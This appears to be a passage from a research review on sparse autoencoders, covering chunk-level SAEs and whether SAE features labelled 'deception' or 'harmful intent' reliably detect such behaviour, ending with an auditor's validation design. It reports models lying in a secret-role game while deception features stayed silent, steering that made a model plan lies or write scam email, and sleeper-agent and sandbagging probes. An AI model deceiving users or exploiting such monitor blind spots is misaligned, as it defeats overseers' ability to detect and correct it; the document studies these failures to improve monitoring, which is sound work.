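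hⱼ(t) = ρⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − ρⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The state follows the current token when ρⱼ is near 0, and takes about 70 tokens to lose half its strength when ρⱼ is 0.99. Most features became fast during training, and these often responded to letters, substrings or grammatical patterns. The slowest 1 percent followed broader subjects. A probe using the slowest features identified the current subject almost as well as one using features chosen with the subject labels.

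The slow features fired more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, which fits the earlier evidence that full stops carry information about the whole sentence. So a slow feature can still depend on particular tokens for its input. Automatic labels also predicted the activity of slow features less well than that of fast features (0.79 versus 0.89 in Gemma).

*Priors in Time* (2025) takes a related approach, separating the part of each activation that recent context predicts from the part that is new.

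### Averaging over a turn

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an SAE on the average vector of each turn in a conversation. An average has the same shape as a single token's vector, so the architecture and loss didn't need to change. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a dictionary of 32,768 features.

One test measured how well the features describe a response. A language model summarized the response in 24 fields, such as topic, tone and intent. A language-model judge then chose which of two lists of feature labels matched the summary more completely. The turn-averaged list won 87.9 percent of the comparisons. But when the judge had to pick the right response out of ten from the labels alone, it succeeded 73.9 percent of the time with turn-averaged features and up to 95.0 percent with ordinary ones. Averaging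 evidently keeps the general character of a text but loses some of the details that identify it.

The size of the first result depends heavily on the judge. In a separate check, writing the first words of the judge's reply for it, a common way to control its format, cut the win rate from 83.1 to 49.1 percent, about chance. With a smaller judge, the same change raised the win rate from 62.7 to 82.7 percent. A comparison of text embeddings, which needs no judge, also ranked turn-averaged features first, but only narrowly (0.663 versus 0.647).

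A label for a whole turn can still misdescribe what activates the feature. A turn-averaged feature labeled as incorrect answers to digit puzzles activated on a response that gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the answer is 88). Der and colleagues interpret this as recognition of an error. But the examples they print for that feature are all wrong answers to nearly identical puzzles, so it could equally respond to the puzzle's wording. Testing the feature on a correct answer to the same puzzle would distinguish the two explanations.

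### Predicting the neighboring passage

Averaging changes what the SAE reads, but the SAE still has to reproduce whatever wording survives in the average. In September 2026, *Beyond Token Scale* tested the effect of changing the target as well. Its SAEs work on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The researchers took two neighboring chunks, A and B, from the same document and ran the model on each separately, so that attention couldn't carry information between them. Write μ_A and μ_B for the average activations and x̂(μ_A) for the SAE's output when it reads μ_A. Leaving out a term that revives unused features, the first two losses are

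Mean-Chunk: ‖μ_A − x̂(μ_A)‖²

Cross-Chunk: ½ ‖μ_B − x̂(μ_A)‖² + ½ ‖μ_A − x̂(μ_B)‖²

Mean-Chunk reconstructs the chunk it reads, and Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbor. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both:

[ ‖μ_A − x̂(μ_A)‖² / b₁ + α ‖μ_B − ŷ(μ_A)‖² / b₂ ] / (1 + α)

The prediction ŷ uses only the first half of the dictionary. The constants b₁ and b₂ are the errors from always guessing the average target, which puts the two tasks on the same scale. The main experiments set α to 0.25, so reconstruction gets 80 percent of the weight.

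In Cross-Chunk, a feature for a word in A is useful only if the word helps predict B. Some words do help because they tend to recur. If A contains "lava", B probably does too, so a feature for that token would still improve the prediction. The same is true of anything else that neighboring passages share, such as language, layout or writing style.

The researchers trained all three versions, along with a BatchTopK and a temporal SAE, on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Every dictionary had 65,536 features, with about 128 active per input, and was trained on the same billion tokens of text. Mean-Chunk explained 93.8 percent of the variance in its targets. Predicting a neighbor is harder, and Cross-Chunk came close to the 68 percent explained by even a network with no sparsity limit.

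### Counting high-level features

To see how common general features were, the researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. For each one, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read ten passages from different documents that activated the feature strongly. It didn't know which SAE the feature came from or how strongly each passage had activated it. A feature counted as high-level only if

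- one meaning or function was the best explanation for at least six of the ten passages, and
- no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them.

By this test, 17.2 percent of BatchTopK features were high-level, compared with 16.8 percent for the temporal SAE and 34.8 percent for Mean-Chunk. With samples of 1,000, sampling error is at most about three points either way. The near-tie between the first two suggests that making neighboring tokens share features added hardly any high-level features.

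The remaining 83 percent of BatchTopK features aren't all token-bound. A feature also fails if the judge finds no pattern. The instructions class named entities as a surface rule, so a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might fail even if it worked in several languages.

The format may also favor chunk-level features. A token-level feature can fire at one place in a passage, and a judge without the activation values has to work out where. A feature that describes the whole passage is easier to recognize. The judge sees only passages where the feature fires, so the test can't show whether a feature often misses the concept it seems to track. The count also comes from one language model following one set of instructions, which is a concern given how much a change of format affected the judge of turn-averaged features. A twofold difference under blind conditions is still good evidence that averaging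 changes what the dictionary learns, but the percentages are less certain.

### Recognizing content without the usual words

The same paper includes two tests that rely less on labels. The first follows up on the earlier finding that candidate reasoning features mostly follow cue words. A language model wrote passages that each contained one of five kinds of reasoning, such as planning or backtracking (giving up one approach and trying another). For each kind, the researchers chose one feature per dictionary and set a threshold that at most 5 percent of ordinary documents exceeded. They then tested these features on rewritten passages that kept either the reasoning or the cue words, but not both.

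Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66 percent of the passages without cue words, while both token-level dictionaries detected under 5 percent. This is the clearest sign so far that a single feature can detect a pattern of reasoning across different wordings.

However, the design of the comparison favors the chunk-level features. The rewriting removed the words that had activated the BatchTopK and temporal features, but the researchers didn't look for words that Mean-Chunk's feature might depend on. They defend this choice by arguing that someone searching for examples of reasoning would want to find those without obvious cues. That is a sensible practical test, but it doesn't show that Mean-Chunk's feature has no cues of its own.

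Backtracking is also a favorable example. The paper's overall score averages the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it correctly ignores, so a feature that never fires would score 50. BatchTopK scored 46.6 and the temporal SAE 25.9. Three other versions of Joint-Chunk, with larger values of α, did better, scoring between 59.2 and 64.0, but that is only 9 to 14 points above a feature that never fires.

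The second test, retrieval, uses the SAE's features for one passage to find another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two passages share at most a tenth of their combined vocabulary. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0 percent of the time, against 64.1 percent for the temporal SAE, the best token-level dictionary. The rate for random guessing would be 0.7 percent.

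Cross-Chunk had an advantage here, since it was trained to predict other passages from the same document. The limit on shared wording also applies to whole words rather than tokens. If a tokenizer splits "volcano" and "volcanic" after "volcan", two passages can have no words in common and still share that token. And the test compares entire sets of features, so it doesn't show that any single feature tracks a concept.

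### Reconstructing a reasoning step

Longer units don't always discourage features from following tokens. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, cut written solutions into steps at punctuation marks and line breaks. An encoder reads the earlier steps C and the current one, then compresses the current step into a sparse vector z. A decoder sees C and z and has to write out the step's L tokens:

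L_step = −(1/L) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | C, z, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) + λ‖z‖₁

Because the decoder also receives C, z only needs to hold what is new in the step. To test this, the researchers decoded z with a different set of earlier steps in place of C. Language models rated how independent the resulting text was from the original context, and the average rating was at least 4.9 out of 5.

However, the first term rewards the vector for helping to predict exact tokens. On grade-school math problems, a probe using the vector from the Llama-3.2-1B version predicted a step's length to within about 2 tokens, while always guessing the average gave an error of 28. The vector also nearly determined the step's first token. The token count and first token would both change with a different tokenizer, even if the step's text stayed the same.

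Results for meaning were less clear. A probe classified steps as correct or incorrect with 80.6 percent accuracy, compared with 74.4 percent for the better token-level baseline. On harder problems, the token-level baseline was slightly ahead (86.9 versus 86.2 percent). The vectors also weren't very sparse, with 16 to 29 percent of entries active. The encoder and decoder start as copies of a small language model and are then trained on this new task, so their features may not reflect how the original model works.

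### What averaging loses

A feature computed from an average can show that a passage is about poisoning, but not which sentence mentions it. Applying the SAE for whole turns to single tokens doesn't solve this. When Der and colleagues tried it, the normalized error was 1.80, worse than the 1 from always outputting zero.

They also trained a nested SAE in which half of the features reconstruct the average and the full dictionary reconstructs each token. Its error on single tokens was almost as low as an ordinary SAE's (0.167 versus 0.162). But its feature lists won only 31.5 percent of the comparisons with other lists, so it lost most of the improvement in description.

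Averages may also capture a passage's topic better than its claims about that topic. "The bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" differ by one token. Attention carries the effect of "not" to later positions, so it affects more than one vector, but the difference could still be small in a passage of 128 tokens. This problem is probably worse for Cross-Chunk, since the neighboring passage is likely to share the topic but may not repeat the claim. The cue-only passages test something similar because they keep the topic and remove the reasoning, but they change the events throughout the passage, which is a much larger difference than a single negation.

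### Would these features survive a change of segmentation?

None of these methods seems to have been tested on the same text split into different tokens. Removing cue words and limiting shared vocabulary both change the words along with the tokens, so neither shows what would happen if only the token boundaries moved.

Chunk-level SAEs still depend on the tokenizer in at least two ways. First, averaging over tokens gives more weight to words that are split into more pieces. If "revolution" is a single token, it contributes one vector, but re|vol|ution contributes three, and the model computes two of them before it has seen the whole word. Second, the tokenizer determines how much text fits in a chunk with a fixed number of tokens. At the rates Karne measured for Gemma, 64 tokens would hold about 52 English words but only about 28 words of Serbian in Cyrillic. Turns and reasoning steps avoid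 the second problem because their boundaries come from the text.

A chunk-level SAE would be easier to test than an ordinary one because it produces one set of features per passage, so the researcher wouldn't have to match token positions. The researcher could compare the features active under canonical and random segmentations, provided the passage covers the same characters in both, and then repeat the comparison with an ordinary SAE's features averaged over the passage.

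The result would probably depend on how much of the text was resegmented. If only a few words were split differently, averaging should hide most of the change. If every word were split, the model might treat the whole passage as misspelled, as Zheng and colleagues' experiments suggest. That signal would appear at nearly every position, so averaging would preserve it, as it does a topic.

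## Do safety readings of features survive a change of tokenizer?

An auditor who wants to know whether a model deceives its users might find a feature labeled "deception" and watch when it fires. To rely on that feature, the auditor has to draw four conclusions, and each needs its own evidence:

| What the auditor concludes | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The feature fires on examples of deception | Passages that activate it |
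| It tracks deception | Deceptive texts without the usual words, and honest texts with them |
| Its silence means that there is no deception | Deceptive texts chosen without looking at the feature |
| The same reading holds for the next model | The same tests on that model, with its own tokenizer |

A label is usually based on only the first kind of evidence. That isn't enough to show that the feature tracks deception, because inserting a few words can activate many features with general labels.

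It is even harder to interpret cases where the feature doesn't fire. If it misses a share m of deceptive answers and fires wrongly on a share f of honest ones, the absence of firing multiplies the odds of deception by m / (1 − f). Suppose 1 percent of answers are deceptive and f is 0.05. If the feature misses 40 percent of deceptive answers, the absence of firing lowers the probability of deception only to 0.42 percent. If it misses 2 percent, the probability falls to 0.02 percent. The interpretation therefore depends heavily on the miss rate, which can't be measured from passages that activate the feature.

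### The safety-related features of 2024

The best-known safety-related features come from Claude 3 Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues found features for security flaws and backdoors in code, gender bias, slurs, flattery, secrecy, treacherous turns, scam emails and biological weapons. They illustrated these features with passages chosen from the 20 that activated each one most strongly, and they steered the model by forcing some features to fire.

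Steering mostly had the effects that the features' labels suggest. The model planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user when the secrecy feature was set to five times its usual maximum. The scam feature could make it write a scam email that it would normally decline to write. Steering could also make the model more honest. When asked to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, which this kind of model can't do. Strengthening either a feature for internal conflict or one for openness and honesty made it admit that it still knew the word.

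These experiments show that a feature's direction affects what the model writes, but not which texts activate the feature. A feature that activates only on the word "secret" could still push the model towards secrecy when a researcher switches it on. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model hadn't used before.

The evidence about which inputs activate these features is strongest for the features related to code. The backdoor feature also fired on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry concealing a USB drive, and text tokens can't explain those activations. Another feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. It therefore isn't just responding to the odd tokens that a misspelling produces.

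There is less evidence for the deception and weapons features. Templeton and colleagues ran their language test on the Golden Gate Bridge feature but not on these. They also had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well about 1,000 activations of a feature fitted its label, but only for the bridge feature and three others with similarly simple labels. The paper uses a simplified tokenizer, partly for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't check from its examples where Claude's own tokenizer split the words.

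The largest dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. An uncommon form of deception could similarly lack its own feature.

The researchers distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". They thought the more interesting question was when such features activate.

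### Lies that leave deception features silent

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked at what such features do while a model lies. They gave each model the transcript of a party game in which the model holds a secret role and other players demand to know which side it is on. Lying improves its chance of winning. All 38 models lied at least once.

The researchers then examined public Gemma Scope features during such lies. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive, and only one, about secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they steered with more than 100 features related to deception, but the model kept lying. With the same method, they could use a feature about bananas to stop the model from mentioning bananas.

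This is direct evidence against treating inactive features as a sign of honesty, but it's preliminary. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and describe the features' activity mostly in words instead of rates. They also don't establish why the features stayed inactive. One plausible reason is that the labels describe text about deception, while the lies look like ordinary statements, such as "I am a Snail", which is a lie only if the speaker belongs to the other team.

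In a second experiment, the whole pattern of feature activity separated prompts that led a model to trade on inside information from prompts that it refused. DeLeeuw and colleagues consider this more promising. But the features that differed most included "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Financial trading transactions". These describe the format and subject of the text, so the result is weak evidence that the SAE had found deception.

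### Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more careful test of SAE features as safety detectors. They trained detectors for Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 prompts to recognize when a user wants help with something harmful, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test set included harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

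A linear probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. A probe combining about 20 features could fit them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The SAE lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They were unsure what else had gone wrong. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The team gave SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data.

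Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary linear probes on 113 classification tasks. In eight tests with altered inputs, such as translations or changed names, the SAE probes often generalized worse.

An earlier result from Anthropic suggests the opposite. For *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize harmful questions about biological weapons. On questions translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64, the classifier using SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one using raw activations. Translation and encoding replace nearly all the tokens, so a combination of many features can still identify harmful questions after such a change. But the SAE was trained on extra biology text, and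 in some comparisons raw activations did better on questions written by people. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the baseline was also too weak. In their own tests, SAE probes that took each feature's highest activity over the whole text beat a simple linear probe on 19.6 percent of datasets. When they gave the baseline a better way to combine token positions, the share fell to 8.7 percent. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports an advantage for SAE features on safety tasks too, but Kantamneni and colleagues note that it compares them only with probes that read a single token.

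These studies test features as detectors of concepts specified in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are weakest at such tasks and more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. On that view, an auditor might use an SAE to find suspicious patterns, then train a probe to monitor them.

### Linear probes can fail too

The near-perfect score for harmful intent makes linear probes look more reliable than they are. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was either honest or deceptive. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two unfamiliar datasets about insider trading, but 0.606 on a third about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which is not far above chance.

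Probes trained on the new datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain the necessary information. The original probe had learned a direction that suited the role-playing scenarios better than it suited deception in general. Yoo and Skapars think it relied on surface features of those scenarios, but they didn't test this by intervening on the model.

They then had a language model describe the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, and kept the 19 that seemed, from their descriptions, most likely to generalize. Restricting a probe to these raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. So descriptions can help find directions that generalize, but they're not reliable enough to replace tests on new data.

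Individual decisions can also change while average performance stays good. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained linear safety classifiers on the SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, froze them, and altered the prompts. The changes included irrelevant context, a different format, and small edits to punctuation or wording. AUROC stayed above 0.90 for every kind of change, yet between 4.2 and 9.5 percent of decisions changed.

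Because the classifier is linear, the change in its score is exactly

Δz = Σ w_f Δa_f

where w_f is the weight of feature f and Δa_f is the change in its scaled activity. Suppose a harmful prompt scores 0.3 above the threshold. If a feature with weight 0.8 falls by 0.5 and nothing else changes, the score drops by 0.4 and the classifier misses the prompt. Mei and Ma found that a median of about 20 features per case carried much of the change. Restoring these to their original values reversed 72 percent of the errors. An auditor can use the same sum to find out which features caused a failure.

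### Did wording or tokens cause the failures?

The clearest failure due to wording or language concerns a harmless subject. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French versions. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English phrase and didn't fire on the French one at all. Someone who read its label, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in French.

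Other detectors responded to punctuation. In Smith and colleagues' data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating them from the harmful prompts. They fixed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature for full stops could distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people with an AUROC of 0.82, in a dataset where the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop.

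None of these studies presented the same string with different token boundaries. The "living room" result doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because translation also changes the words and the language. Question marks and full stops are tokens, but the features tied to them don't depend on where the tokenizer cuts words. Nobody has traced the failures on deception or harmful intent to tokens.

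Some of the tests were also unlikely to reveal such a problem. Smith and colleagues got comparable results by reading activations at the marker that ends the user's turn, which is the same token in every prompt. In all 27 SAEs they examined, Mei and Ma found that added context and new formats changed features more than small edits did. But they measured at a part of the prompt that stayed the same, so they didn't see what happened at the edited words.

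### When the next model has a new tokenizer

Developers sometimes change tokenizers between model versions. Anthropic introduced an updated tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, and says the same input can produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. At the upper end, a text of 1,000 tokens becomes 1,350, so at least 350 boundaries are new. Boundaries can also move when the token count stays the same. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 also have different tokenizers, which the earlier comparison of morpheme boundaries scored separately.

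A model with a new tokenizer usually needs its own SAE, so an auditor can't keep using the old feature, and often only its label carries over. Even a feature that both models share can have different effects in each, so the label "deception" on a feature in the new model is a new hypothesis that has to be tested there.

The alarm threshold also needs resetting. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the feature fires on any token, and the feature fires wrongly on one token in 10,000. If these errors were independent, an honest text of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 9.5 percent of the time. If a new tokenizer split the same text into 1,350 tokens, that rate would rise to 12.6 percent, even if the feature were just as accurate per token.

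Unlike a feature, the text used to build a detector can be reused on a model with a different tokenizer. In a post on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, Anthropic reported that probes built from the same generic question-and-answer pairs worked well across several base models. The pairs are ordinary text, so any tokenizer can process them. This shows that the same method can produce a working detector for more than one model, but not that a detector trained on one model will work on another.

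### How to validate one "deception" feature

Suppose an auditor wants to use a feature labeled "deception" to detect a model's deceptive answers. The auditor should choose the scoring rule and threshold before looking at any test results. For example, the score could be the feature's highest activation on the answer's tokens, and the threshold could be the value that 5 percent of a separate set of honest answers exceed.

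The main test could use 100 scenarios, each in four versions. In one scenario, an assistant selling a used car has an inspection report, and a buyer asks about the brakes:

| | Answer: "The brakes are fine" | Answer: "The brakes are worn" |
|---|---|---|
| **Report: brakes fine** | Deceptive: no | Deceptive: yes |
| **Report: brakes worn** | Deceptive: yes | Deceptive: no |

Each answer appears in one honest version and one deceptive version, and so does each report. A feature that follows only a word, a token or the subject of brakes will therefore fire equally often on honest and deceptive answers. To distinguish them, a feature has to respond to the relation between the report and the answer. Further scenarios should include honest mistakes, such as an assistant repeating an outdated report, because otherwise a feature for false statements would be mistaken for a feature for deception.

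The 100 scenarios give 200 deceptive and 200 honest answers. The auditor then varies one thing at a time:

- **Wording:** paraphrases, translations and a second script, with native speakers checking that the meaning hasn't changed.
- **Cue words:** honest passages that contain words such as "lie", "secret" and "trust me".
- **Setting:** irrelevant context, new formatting and different punctuation.
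- **Token boundaries:** the same answer cut into different tokens. As a control, the auditor makes the same number of extra cuts in an earlier, neutral part of the text.
- **Source:** answers that the model itself gives when it has something to gain by lying. People judge these from the record, without seeing the feature's activity.

The auditor should also run every test on a linear probe trained on the same activations and labels, partly to show whether the feature is worth using. For each variation, the auditor records the share of deceptive answers the feature detects, the share of honest answers it wrongly flags, and the share of decisions that change, which AUROC alone would not show.

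Suppose the results for the 200 deceptive answers look like this, with the feature firing on 10 of the 200 honest ones:

| Version of the text | Feature catches | Probe catches |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tokens | 184 | 186 |
| Answer cut differently | 110 | 178 |
| Earlier text cut differently | 176 | 182 |

The feature makes 74 fewer detections when the answer is split into different tokens, but only 8 fewer under the control. The probe still makes 178 detections, so the information is still present in the model and the feature depends on the usual tokens.

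In this case, the auditor could still use the feature on the current model, because that model normally receives text in its usual tokens. But the auditor would be wrong to call it a concept feature without qualification, or to expect a feature with the same label to work under a new tokenizer.

Different results would justify different claims. The cutoffs here are only examples, and an auditor would set stricter ones where a missed lie could do more damage:

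| Claim | Result that would justify it |
|---|---|
| It responds to deception in these scenarios | It catches most deceptive answers and fires on about 5 percent of honest ones |
| It tracks deception across wordings | It catches nearly as many after paraphrase and translation, and cue words in honest text don't raise false alarms |
| It doesn't depend on token boundaries | Cutting the answer differently costs no more detections than the control |
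| Its silence is evidence of honesty | It misses few of the model's own lies, including kinds that played no part in choosing the feature |
| The reading holds for the next model | The new model's feature passes the same tests with the new tokenizer |

The claim that an inactive feature means there is no lie needs the most data. Even if the feature missed none of 200 independent lies, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. This limit applies only to lies like those in the test.

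None of these results would show that the model uses the feature when it lies. To test this, the auditor has to change the feature without also introducing the SAE's reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the appropriate edit:

x′ = x + (f′ − f) d

Here x is the original activation vector, f and f′ are the feature's activity before and after the edit, and d is the feature's direction. The auditor should compare the edit's effect with the effects of equally large changes to other features. If the lies stop but the model also becomes incoherent, the edit has probably damaged the model in general.

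For the next model, the auditor runs the same texts through the new tokenizer. The auditor uses half of the scenarios to find the new model's best candidate feature and the other half to score it, with a new threshold and a new probe. If the feature fails, the old reading doesn't apply to the new model, whether or not the tokenizer caused the failure.
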